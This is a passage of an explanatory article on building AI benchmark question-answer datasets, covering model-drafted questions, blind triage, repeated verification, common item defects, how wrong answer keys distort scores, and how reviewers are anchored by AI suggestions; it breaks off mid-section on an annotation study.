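# Building question-answer datasets with AI-assisted question writing, blind triage and repeated verification

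## What the method is and what can go wrong with a question

A question-answer dataset is a collection of questions stored with their answers. Researchers use such datasets to test language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. They put each question to the model, compare its reply with the stored answer, and report the share of matches as a score. A benchmark is a test dataset with a scoring rule that a research community shares to compare models. Benchmark scores influence which models companies release and where they invest. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks will also help to classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

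People used to write the questions themselves or take them from school and professional exams. Language models now write many of them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% drew at least some of their material from a language model. Often people write or choose some questions, a model drafts many more, and people decide which to keep.

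The method has three steps. *AI-assisted augmentation* means using a language model to draft new questions, or to expand, vary or complete existing ones, for people to curate. *Blind triage* is a first sorting of the drafts by reviewers who cannot see information that could sway them, such as the proposed answer. *Iterative verification* means checking the questions in rounds and rechecking any that someone changes.

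Projects combine these steps differently, as there is no standard procedure. For *TQTS-Bench* (2026), a test of turning plain-language questions into database queries, two annotators each wrote a query for every candidate question without seeing the candidate answer or the other annotator's work. If the results differed, an adjudicator revised the question or its answer, and both annotators started over until the results matched. In *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (2025), physicians and medical trainees first judged 36,210 question-answer pairs with the answers in view. A model, DeepSeek-R1, then answered each question from scratch. A wrong reply marked the question as suspect, though it could also mean only that the model did not know the answer.

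### One item from draft to correction

The unit of work is the *item*, which consists of one question, its answer key and any answer options, source passage or explanation. The key is the answer marked as correct in the dataset, though it may be wrong. The wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors. A well-kept item also has a provenance, which is a record of who or what wrote, edited and checked each part.

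Suppose a teacher writes a seed question, one from which others will follow: "A train leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 06:10. How long is the journey?" A language model turns it into a harder candidate, a question nobody has accepted yet: "A flight leaves London at 22:40 and lands in New York at 01:10. How long is the flight?" The model supplies four options, 2 h 30 min, 6 h 30 min, 7 h 30 min and 12 h 30 min, and makes 7 h 30 min the key because New York is five hours behind London.

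Next comes triage, in which a reviewer who cannot see the key sorts candidates into accept, revise, reject or refer to an expert. The reviewer marks this item "revise" because the clock times might be local or might both be London time, and an editor adds "both times are local". Two people then solve the item key-blind, that is, before they see the key, and they disagree. One gets 7 h 30 min. The other has imagined a flight on 20 March and gets 6 h 30 min, which is correct for that date, because the United States puts its clocks forward before Britain does and the gap is four hours for two or three weeks. This means that a distractor that looked like an arithmetic slip was also a right answer. The editor writes the five-hour difference into the question, both people get 7 h 30 min on the new version, and the item goes into the dataset. Each complete pass of checking is a verification round.

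The last round is needed even when a repair looks harmless, because rewriting a question can introduce new errors. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave three language models flawed items from the TruthfulQA benchmark, told the models what was wrong with each item, and asked for corrected versions. According to their automated judges, the share of items with two or more writing errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had an error that the original lacked.

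Questions tend to stay unchanged after release. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced wrong answers that had passed uncorrected from older datasets into newer ones built from them. In Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), Stanford researchers describe the prevailing practice as "publish-and-forget" and argue for ongoing maintenance, which benchmark makers are often reluctant to commit to.

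Even datasets written by experts can need large repairs when someone rechecks them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones.

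### Six defects

An item is valid when it meets its specification (the statement of what it should test and how) and has an answer key that its makers can defend. Catalogues of what can go wrong classify the faults differently. Balepur and colleagues borrow 19 item-writing rules from education research, while *ErrEval* (2026) sorts eleven error types in machine-written questions into structural, linguistic and content-related ones. Six kinds of fault are enough for deciding what a reviewer has to check.

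The simplest fault is a *wrong key*, such as "six" for the question "How many sides does a heptagon have?" Such an item looks hard in a table of results because good models miss it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used models' answers to estimate the difficulty of items in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. An earlier re-check of the exam had flagged 374 of the 5,984 items that the study could match, or 6.25%. The flagged items averaged +1.86 on the study's difficulty scale, and the rest averaged −0.10.

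An item can also have *two defensible answers*. For example, "Which is the longest river in the world?" has two if the options include both the Nile and the Amazon, since the answer depends on how one measures. Language models tend to introduce this defect when they write distractors. A model wrote many of the extra options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Balepur and colleagues report that one MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the machine-written distractors is "does not change". Using automated judges, they estimated that 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items have a correct answer among the options marked wrong. The new options were meant to lower models' scores and did, but part of the drop came from models splitting their choices between two correct answers.

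A question can also have a *missing assumption*. "What does £100 grow to in two years at 5% interest?" has the key £110.25, which is right if the bank compounds once a year and wrong if it pays simple interest. No question states everything. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sensibly treats an omission as a defect when the solver needs the assumption to reach the intended answer and cannot infer it unambiguously from the text. By that test, the first draft of the flight question was arguably clear about local time, since no airliner has ever flown from London to New York in two and a half hours. Its defect was the unstated assumption about the date.

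Such omissions are common even in specialists' work. Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. The physicists dropped one problem and corrected the statements or reference solutions of 29 others. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure.

Other items are too easy because their *wording reveals the answer*. If "An animal that eats both plants and meat is an…" is followed by carnivore, herbivore, omnivore and predator, grammar is enough to answer it, since only "omnivore" can follow "an". One common way to look for such cues is to give a model the options without the question and check whether it still picks the key. This overcounts shortcuts, because the model may have worked out what the question was. Given styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the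 can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it inferred that the question is probably about recycling, which takes the knowledge the item was meant to test. When Balepur and colleagues excluded cases where models had guessed the original question, the share of TruthfulQA items counted as having a shortcut fell from 83% to 6%.

*Dependence on unstated context* occurs when a question refers to something the test-taker doesn't have, such as "According to the second table, which region grew fastest?" with no table provided. This is a risk when a model drafts questions from a passage that the test-taker will not see. It occurs in exam questions too. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, lists 107 questions that all twelve of its models got wrong, and one of those questions refers to a figure that the dataset does not contain.

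The sixth defect is that a question *tests the wrong ability*. For example, a dataset meant to measure skill at diagnosis might ask, "In what year did doctors first treat a patient with insulin?" The wording is clear and the answer key, 1922, is right, but the question tests memory for dates.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists faulty grading among the faults that make a question invalid. Stanford HAI reports that in one benchmark, where the key was "$5", the scoring program rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". The flight question would have the same problem if its makers removed the answer options and the program rejected "7.5 hours". A reviewer who reads only the question and its key won't notice this, so someone also has to check graded replies.

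### When sound questions add up to the wrong test

Key-blind solving can't catch the flaw in the insulin question, because every competent reviewer will answer 1922 and agree with the key. The flaw concerns *construct validity*, a term from psychology that Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark sets out to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity, such as "reasoning", that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure a person's height. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of unrelated abilities less closely (discriminant validity).

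Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that many papers treat as a test of reasoning. To solve one, a model has to read the story, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, and a low score does not show which of these went wrong. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to remove arithmetic as a factor. Bean and colleagues prefer to change the test so that it accepts an unevaluated expression as the answer. Selecting questions from a competition that bans calculators can also mislead, because those questions use convenient numbers and success on them predicts little about arithmetic with inconvenient ones. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of construct validity.

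Repairing a question can change what it tests. Once the flight question states the five-hour difference, it no longer requires knowledge of time zones. That is an improvement if the specification was for an arithmetic question, but if it was for a geography question, the edit preserves the answer key while removing the knowledge the question was meant to test.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Developers often accept a few per cent of bad items in *training* data, the examples a model learns from. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to write medical training items and had experts review a 10% sample after each round of generation. Generation stopped when quality was stable, with 94.8% of the reviewed items passing the last audit. That is a reasonable place to stop for training data because, as Land and Bikel put it,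 noise averages out over many examples. In a test, each key is treated as the truth, so a model that gives the right answer to a wrongly keyed item loses the point. A test also has to meet more requirements. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, propose ten criteria for machine-written benchmarks and mark six as distinctive to test data, including a match with the ability under test and agreement with the results of a human-made benchmark.

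A short formula gives the size of the damage. Let *r* be the share of items with wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on sound items, and *b* the rate at which its answers happen to match the wrong keys. Then

measured score = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

If a model answers 95% of sound items correctly, 10% of the dataset's keys are wrong, and the model has a 5% chance of matching a wrong key, its score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. On a leaderboard, the model appears to fail on 14% of questions when its true failure rate is 5%. About two thirds of the apparent failures come from items with wrong keys, and that share grows as models improve. A perfect solver that never matched a wrong key would score 0.90 and appear to have room for improvement.

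Yuan and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to recover *a* from a measured score. They conclude that if two models match wrong keys equally often, the noise does not alter the statistical significance of their ranking. That is true of scores already measured, because the correction multiplies the gap and its margin of error by the same factor. But wrong keys still make a real difference between models harder to detect. If two models with true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 answer 1,000 sound items, the expected gap is about 4.3 standard errors. With 10% wrong keys and *b* at 0.05 for both, the expected scores fall to 0.86 and 0.815, and the gap shrinks to about 2.7 standard errors.

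The assumption of equal *b* is the weak point. If a second model is right on only 92% of sound items but matches half of the wrong keys, it scores 0.828 + 0.05 = 0.878 and overtakes the better model. A model could have a *b* this high because it saw the released answers in training, or because it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the key. Shared mistakes are one source of self-bias, the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote or graded.

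Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised. They also credit *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) with showing that small fractions of wrong labels can distort rankings, so the problem is older than machine-written questions.

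### Cheap drafts, scarce checking

Language models have made it cheaper to draft questions. The system of Yuan and colleagues produces a multiple-choice item in about 0.4 minutes for about half a US cent. When they checked 80 of its items by hand, three had wrong answer keys and three had no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could well be half or double that.

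At those rates, ten thousand candidates cost $50 and include about 750 faulty ones. These look like the rest, so finding them takes people who can answer the questions. At ten minutes per item, a competent reviewer would need roughly 1,670 hours for one pass. A second key-blind solver doubles that, not counting the time to re-check revisions. Some projects appear to skip this work entirely. Of 39 multiple-choice datasets that Balepur and colleagues surveyed, 23% reported no quality control.

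## How language models draft and expand questions

A language model can help write a question at several points. It can write a whole item from a textbook chapter or just add one more wrong option. The table lists five common operations with abbreviated instructions. Working versions are longer and often include sample items.

| Operation | Input | Instruction | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
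| Drafting from a document | A passage, paper or chapter | "Write multiple-choice questions that this text answers, and mark the key." | Complete candidates | The question concerns a trivial detail, or mentions a text that the test-taker will not have |
| Deriving variants | A seed question and its key | "Write new versions that need the same reasoning." | A family of related candidates | New wording changes the answer, but the old key stays |
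| Making a minimal edit | An item with its key | "Change as little as possible so that a different answer becomes correct." | A near-twin with a new key | The answer does not change, or the text now contradicts itself |
| Adding distractors | A question, its key and any existing options | "Write six more wrong options that a poorly prepared student might choose." | A longer list of options | A new option is also right, or nobody would choose it |
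| Suggesting inside an annotation tool | Whatever the annotator has open or has typed | "Propose a question about this passage." | Text that the annotator accepts, edits or ignores | The annotator accepts a poor suggestion because it is there |

Among these failures, an absurd option is much easier to spot than a key carried over from a seed question, because the key looks correct until somebody works out the answer.

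### Drafting from a document

Time-Sensitive Networking is a set of standards for networks, such as those in cars and aircraft, whose messages must arrive within a guaranteed time. In *TSNBench*, Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions from 83 published research papers to test what models know about these standards. Claude Sonnet 4 first extracted technical terms and acronyms, using only definitions in the papers, and experts resolved duplicates. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote questions using the papers and the list of terms. The team assigned the papers in rotation, so only one model wrote questions for each paper. Because a model may favour certain positions for the right answer, the team shuffled the answer options before anyone reviewed the questions.

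Five specialists reviewed the 1,326 questions the models had produced. They could accept, revise or reject a question, or mark it doubtful and pass it to the other reviewers. The team discarded any question on which the reviewers reached no consensus. The review removed 387 questions (29%) and left 939. The specialists also revised 185. If all of the revised questions are among the 939, the specialists kept 754 of the original drafts (57%) unchanged.

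That is a much worse yield than Yuan and colleagues' 7.5% error rate would suggest, but their figure covered only faulty answers, while the networking specialists also rejected misleading or irrelevant questions. Anyone planning a similar project should probably use the higher rejection rate, since irrelevant questions take up reviewers' time too.

Rotation keeps any one model's tendencies from shaping the whole dataset. The questions still aren't independent of each other, because all three models were guided by a list of terms that came from Claude Sonnet 4. Each paper also went to only one model, so nobody can compare the questions different models would write about the same text.

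A dataset drafted this way also covers topics in proportion to how much its sources discuss them. One mechanism, the Time-Aware Shaper, accounts for 36.1% of the final questions because researchers have written more about it. A model told to write questions that a text answers will mostly write questions whose answers can be looked up in that text. The sixteen models that Debnath and colleagues tested scored between 67% and 95% on the multiple-choice questions. The same team had experts write 200 more problems, which required the model to calculate the longest possible delay in a given network. On the harder of the two types, even the best model, GPT-5, was off by 150.2 microseconds on average, a large error in a field where tens of microseconds can matter. The drafted questions test knowledge of the field's vocabulary and mechanisms, so a score of 95% on them is a poor measure of engineering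 skill.

Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, had people choose the source material before a model drafted any questions, whereas in TSNBench the model chose what in a paper to ask about. Their dataset, IslamicTurathBench, has 3,465 Arabic items on classical Islamic scholarship. Three professors chose 35 source works, and the team selected passages by hand, overseen by a researcher. People filtered the model's drafts, controlled the Arabic wording and set the reference answers, and specialists reviewed the result. One benefit of choosing the material first is even coverage, with between 491 and 497 items in each of the seven fields.

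Human control of the answers matters in this subject because scholars legitimately disagree. An open question about a point of law may have a different right answer in each school, so a person has to narrow the question until only one answer is defensible. A model that drafts from a single passage is given only that passage's answer and is unlikely to account for the others.

Gaben and colleagues call their items "expert-written", although their diagram of the process includes AI-assisted drafting. Both descriptions can be fair, since experts made the final decisions about everything in the dataset. But a reader who sees only the label will assume that experts wrote the questions from scratch. A provenance record avoids this problem if it lists separately who chose the passage, drafted the question, edited it and set the answer key.

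### Drafting more than is needed

Since drafts cost almost nothing, a project can ask for several and keep the best. The usual name for this is *overgenerate-and-filter*. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Take one source, which may be a passage or a seed question.
2. Have the model write several candidates from it, say five.
3. Put the first candidate through a series of tests, one for each requirement in the specification.
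4. If it fails any test, discard it and try the next candidate.
5. Send the first candidate that passes every test to a person, who accepts, revises or rejects it.
6. If none of the five passes, leave the source unused and move on.

A short program can run some tests, such as confirming that there are four different options, that the key is one of them, and that the question doesn't contain the words "according to the passage". If an item should depend on its passage, the project can give a model the question without the passage and discard the item if the model still gets it right. Checking that exactly one option is correct takes judgement, and projects often leave that to another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the question.

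An early large example is *WANLI* (2022), by Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues. It concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers found groups of existing examples with difficult patterns of reasoning and had GPT-3 write new ones with the same patterns. They filtered the output automatically, and crowdworkers then revised and labelled what was left. Because people assigned the labels, GPT-3's errors about the right answer did not go straight into the dataset.

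How much a filter helps depends on how well it separates good drafts from bad ones. Let *d* be the share of drafts with a defect, *s* the share of sound drafts that pass the tests, and *m* the share of defective drafts that pass. Then

defective share after filtering = *dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)*s*)

If 20% of the drafts from an ordinary passage are defective, and the tests pass 90% of sound drafts and 30% of defective ones, then about 8% of the drafts that pass are defective (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72)). Writing fifty drafts instead of five would not lower that share, because the first draft to pass is no better on average than any other that passes. Extra drafts only make it more likely that each passage yields at least one draft that passes.

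Retrying until a draft passes can add defective questions to the dataset. When a passage is hard to write questions about, perhaps 80% of drafts are defective, and by the same formula, so are 57% of the drafts that pass. With one try, the model produces a passing draft for 42% of such passages, and with five tries, for 93%. Retrying therefore adds more items from the passages the model handles worst. A simple precaution is to record how many drafts failed before one passed, and to check more closely those that passed only after many failures.

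Filtering out one fault can also raise the share of items with another. HellaSwag is a set of everyday situations, each with several possible continuations, and a model wrote the wrong ones. GoldenSwag is a filtered version that removes some items and adds none. Balepur and colleagues used automated judges to check both datasets for faults. The share of items judged to have more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, as GoldenSwag's makers intended, but the share judged to have a grammatical mismatch between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

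The procedure depends on a reasonable share of drafts being good and on someone being able to recognise the good ones with little effort. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) found that neither condition held well enough when they tried to have frontier models write the test messages for *HearsayBench*. The dataset consists of 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. Each message must leave the constraint unstated, but a reader from the region must be able to infer it. In one, an Afghan girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. The models stated the constraint outright, made it too obscure to infer, or described the situation as an outsider would, so the researchers wrote all 400 messages themselves.

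More drafts might have helped with the first two faults, since an acceptable message lies somewhere between too plain and too obscure. But if, as Iranmanesh and colleagues argue, the text models learn from comes disproportionately from people who are free to act, every draft will tend to have the same outsider's voice. Checking for that voice also takes a lot of human time, because only people who know the place can say whether a message sounds right. If one draft in fifty were good enough, they would have to read about fifty drafts for each one accepted. The team instead reversed the usual division of labour by having people write the messages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 screen them for constraints stated too openly and for giveaway words. Verifiers from 37 countries then read a random 200 of the messages, each seeing only those set in their own region, and correctly recognised the situation in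 189.

### Variants of a seed question

Take an invented seed question: "Eggs come in boxes of 6. A cook needs 20 eggs. How many boxes must the cook buy?" The key is 4, because three boxes hold only 18 eggs. Asked for variants, a model might return these:

- "A supplier sells chairs only in sets of 6. A school needs 20 chairs. How many sets must it order?" Key: 4.
- "Eggs come in boxes of 6. A cook needs 25 eggs. How many boxes must the cook buy?" Key: 5.
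- "A farmer has 20 eggs and packs them in boxes of 6. How many boxes can the farmer fill?" Key: 4.

The chair question changes the surface details but keeps the answer. The question about 25 eggs makes a minimal edit that changes the answer, and the model has updated the key to match. The farmer's question has the wrong key. The farmer can fill three boxes, with two eggs left over, so the division now rounds down instead of up. Because the numbers and the key both match the seed, a reviewer who checks variants by comparing them with the original will probably pass the question, whereas someone who solves it without seeing the key will answer 3.

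Minimal edits can fail in the opposite way, by leaving the answer unchanged when it was meant to change. If the model had changed 20 eggs to 23, the answer would still have been 4. The original and edited questions need different answers to catch a test-taker who recognises a familiar question and repeats the familiar answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark made entirely of question families. The questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people. Each seed question has four variants with renamed objects, reordered clauses or a changed picture. The variants were meant to test the same ability at the same difficulty, but the answer could change, so the seed's answer was not necessarily correct for a variant. People appear to have written both the seeds and the variants.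 Kelly and colleagues say that they "authored" the seeds and refer to "variant authoring". They describe models as test-takers at that stage, and neither mention nor rule out that a model helped with the wording.

Their procedure is still relevant to machine-written variants because it shows how much can go wrong even in simple questions. Four people solved each of 315 seeds, and the team dropped 64 families whose seed fewer than three of the four had answered correctly. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families (46%) for ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong answer keys, grading problems, or variants that had drifted from their seed. These families had already passed the test with human solvers, but the solvers had seen only the seeds, so checking the variants was left to the audit. Finally, the team dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left 544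 questions.

One reason for the heavy losses may be how the questions were selected. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and variants had to meet a similar condition with seven models. This keeps out questions that every model answers correctly, which would be useless for comparing them. But models are also marked wrong on questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of drafts are defective, and that the filter admits 90% of these and 15% of the sound ones. The formula for filters then gives a defective share of 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.1425), or 24%, almost five times the original share. Any project that selects for difficulty has this problem, so the audit has to come after the selection, as it did here.

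Question families test whether a model's success depends on the wording. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The team's stricter measure counts a family only if the model answers all four of its questions correctly on four attempts each, and the same models averaged 85.8% on it. If those sixteen attempts were independent, a model that got 97% of single attempts right would pass only about 61% of families, so the failures must cluster on particular questions and families.

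The bunching also means that 544 related questions carry less information than 544 unrelated ones. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate margins of error. A project that turns 100 seeds into 1,000 variants will overstate its precision if it calculates uncertainty as though the variants were unrelated. An ambiguity in one seed can also pass to all ten of its variants.

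### Adding wrong options

Extra distractors make lucky guesses rarer. A test-taker who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the options from four to as many as ten for MMLU-Pro.

Adding options makes guessing harder only if the new options are wrong but plausible enough that somebody might choose them. Some MMLU-Pro distractors are also correct, and Balepur and colleagues found implausible distractors in 17% of its items, compared with 7% in MMLU. An option that nobody would choose doesn't change the odds of guessing correctly, while a second correct answer lowers scores. The ten models in their study averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but MMLU-Pro also left out easy questions and added harder ones from other sources, so the extra options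 explain only part of the drop.

Both faults arise because a good distractor has to be close to the truth but still false. If it is too close, it restates the key in other words, and if it is too far away, it is obviously wrong. A model that adds six options to a question it didn't write can make either mistake with each one.

Options from two writers can also differ in ways unrelated to their content. Users of MMLU-Pro later found that in some subjects, the correct option began with a stray space. A person reading the question wouldn't notice the space, but a language model receives it as input and could learn to pick the option that has it. Shuffling the options, as the TSNBench team did, removes position clues but not formatting clues. A program should strip stray spaces and make the punctuation uniform. It is also worth testing whether a simple classifier can tell the original options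 from the added ones, since a test-taker who could do that in a ten-option question would only have to choose among the four original options.

### How badly written items affect scores

Balepur and colleagues checked up to 1,000 items from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for writing errors. Their automated judges applied 19 rules, including one that the problem should be stated in the question and not in the options. In education, an item that breaks two or more of the rules counts as unacceptable. By that standard, 25% to 64% of items were unacceptable in each of the four benchmarks that came from student exams, compared with 77% to 100% in each of the other eight.

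Using a model to write questions doesn't by itself explain the difference. HellaSwag, which has machine-written endings, did worst, and every item in it broke at least two rules. But SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test that experts wrote together with language models, did best of the eight, ahead of several sets written by crowdworkers alone. One dataset of each kind is weak evidence, and HellaSwag dates from 2019, when models wrote far less well. Still, the comparison suggests that human authorship doesn't guarantee quality.

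Ten language models correctly answered 75% of the items with two or more writing errors and 83% of the other items. Some of this eight-point gap may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the writing errors, since a hard question often needs a longer and more complicated text, which has more opportunities to break a rule. The judges that checked for writing errors were also fallible. The best one agreed with human annotators on 81.5% of verdicts, while a judge that always answered "no error" would have agreed on 74.4%.

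The effect on rankings is easier to interpret because all ten models were tested on the same items. Removing the flawed items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first, GPT-5 from first to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Balepur and colleagues found that the order changed more than removing the same number of items at random would explain. The top two scores were very close, at 96.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95.8% for GPT-5, so the result doesn't establish that either model is better. But it suggests that when two models are close, how well the questions are written can decide which one ranks higher.

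### Suggestions while a person writes

In all of these operations, the model produces a draft and a person deals with it afterwards. A model can also help annotators while they write. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues tested this in *Models in the Loop* (2022) with "generative annotation assistants". Crowdworkers wrote questions about short passages, trying to find ones that a question-answering model would get wrong, and could accept, change or reject the assistant's suggestions. Annotation became more than 30% faster, and the share of questions that the question-answering model got wrong rose more than fivefold.

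The gain in speed is clear, but the fooling rate is harder to interpret because an ambiguous question can also fool a model. The selection rule in Humanity's First Exam has the same problem. Someone other than the annotator therefore has to confirm that each question that fools the model has a defensible answer. These tools also make provenance harder to reconstruct, because the annotator and the model may each have written part of the same sentence. The simplest remedy is for the tool to store every suggestion alongside the annotator's final text, so that the project can count how many suggestions annotators accepted unchanged.

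## What happens when reviewers see the AI's suggestion

The farmer in the last section could fill three boxes with 20 eggs, but the model had left the answer key at 4. A reviewer who can see that key is likely to ask whether 4 looks wrong, which is easier than working out how many boxes the farmer can fill. *Anchoring* happens when a value someone has already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The two often occur together, but a colleague's answer can also anchor a reviewer.

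Reviewers can mistakenly accept a wrong suggestion (*undercorrection*) or reject a correct one (*overcorrection*). Undercorrection is usually worse for a dataset because it leaves a wrong answer key in place, whereas a rejected item normally gets checked again.

### Checking an answer or finding one

Statistical offices had this problem long before language models. In a census, clerks assign numeric codes to written descriptions of people's jobs, and other clerks check the codes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes two ways to check. In *dependent verification*, the checker sees the first clerk's code and changes it if it seems wrong. In *independent verification*, the checker assigns a code without seeing the first one, and a rule such as a majority vote settles any difference.

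Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent checkers left half of the errors unchanged. In one study of the 1965 census, three skilled coders independently recoded a sample to establish the right codes. The original check had removed 10 of 19 errors in an easy variable, each person's relationship to the head of the household, and 27 of 80 in industry, which had three-digit codes. The skilled coders disagreed among themselves about some of these cases, so the figures probably make the checkers look worse than they were. But *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) also reports that coders doing dependent checks missed at least half of the errors.

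If checkers miss half of the errors, the quality of the result depends heavily on the first draft. Lyberg came to the unpopular conclusion that an office should have its best coders do the original coding and its weaker ones do the checking. Of Yuan and colleagues' machine-written questions, 7.5% had faulty answers. If reviewers who saw those answers also missed half of the errors, nearly 4% of the questions would still have faulty answers.

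Independent verification can find more errors than a dependent check, even when the checker is less accurate than the draft. Suppose a model writes 1,000 items with 50 wrong keys, and a reviewer who solves them unaided gets 10% wrong. If the reviewer does no worse on the items that the model got wrong, they will answer 45 of those 50 correctly and so disagree with the key. They will also disagree with about 95 correct keys. Someone then has to settle about 140 disagreements, but these include 45 of the wrong keys, compared with the 25 that a dependent check would find by the Swedish rule. In practice, the advantage will be smaller because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

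The main objection to independent checking is the extra work, which was expensive enough that Statistics Sweden did not use it throughout the 1970 census. It can also produce errors. Lyberg cites tests in which an expert judged the number the coders agreed on to be wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, and notes that two coders who have missed an instruction can outvote one who has read it.

### An experiment with emissions figures

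*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studies what makes people miss a wrong suggestion. The researchers hired 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, presented as an AI's answer, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand, which let them control how many were wrong and in what way. Experts had already established the right answers.

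The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if their accuracy put them in the top 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

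Participants who had to type in a correction marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The extra step may still harm a dataset, because missed errors do more damage than wrongly rejected items, and overall accuracy counts both equally. A review form that requires a replacement key for every rejected item will probably let more wrong keys through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones it flags.

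The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people treated the later ones. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, but £0.75 for the top tenth is a weak incentive, and the task may have been too hard for extra effort to help.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of sceptical people might explain the result. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, which suggests that an ordinary group of crowdworkers will tend to accept what the AI proposes.

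The type of error mattered far more than anything the researchers varied between groups. Participants caught 82% of slips such as two swapped digits, about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong row or column, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. In one table the suggestion was right, but seeing why took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% accepted it. Many wrong keys in a difficult test are like these last two cases, where looking carefully doesn't help a reviewer who can't work out the answer.

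Review times would not have revealed the problem, since participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows which conditions make reviewers accept more or fewer errors, but not whether they would have done better without the AI.

### Labels that move towards the model

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include an unaided group. Its 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccination and local support during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a second set came from Boston. For each excerpt, annotators chose the themes that applied from a fixed list, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". People can reasonably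 disagree about such labels. Five annotators read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

The assisted groups saw themes that GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them listed under the excerpt as suggested tags, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a third saw them already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated the first version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and also with the Boston excerpts.

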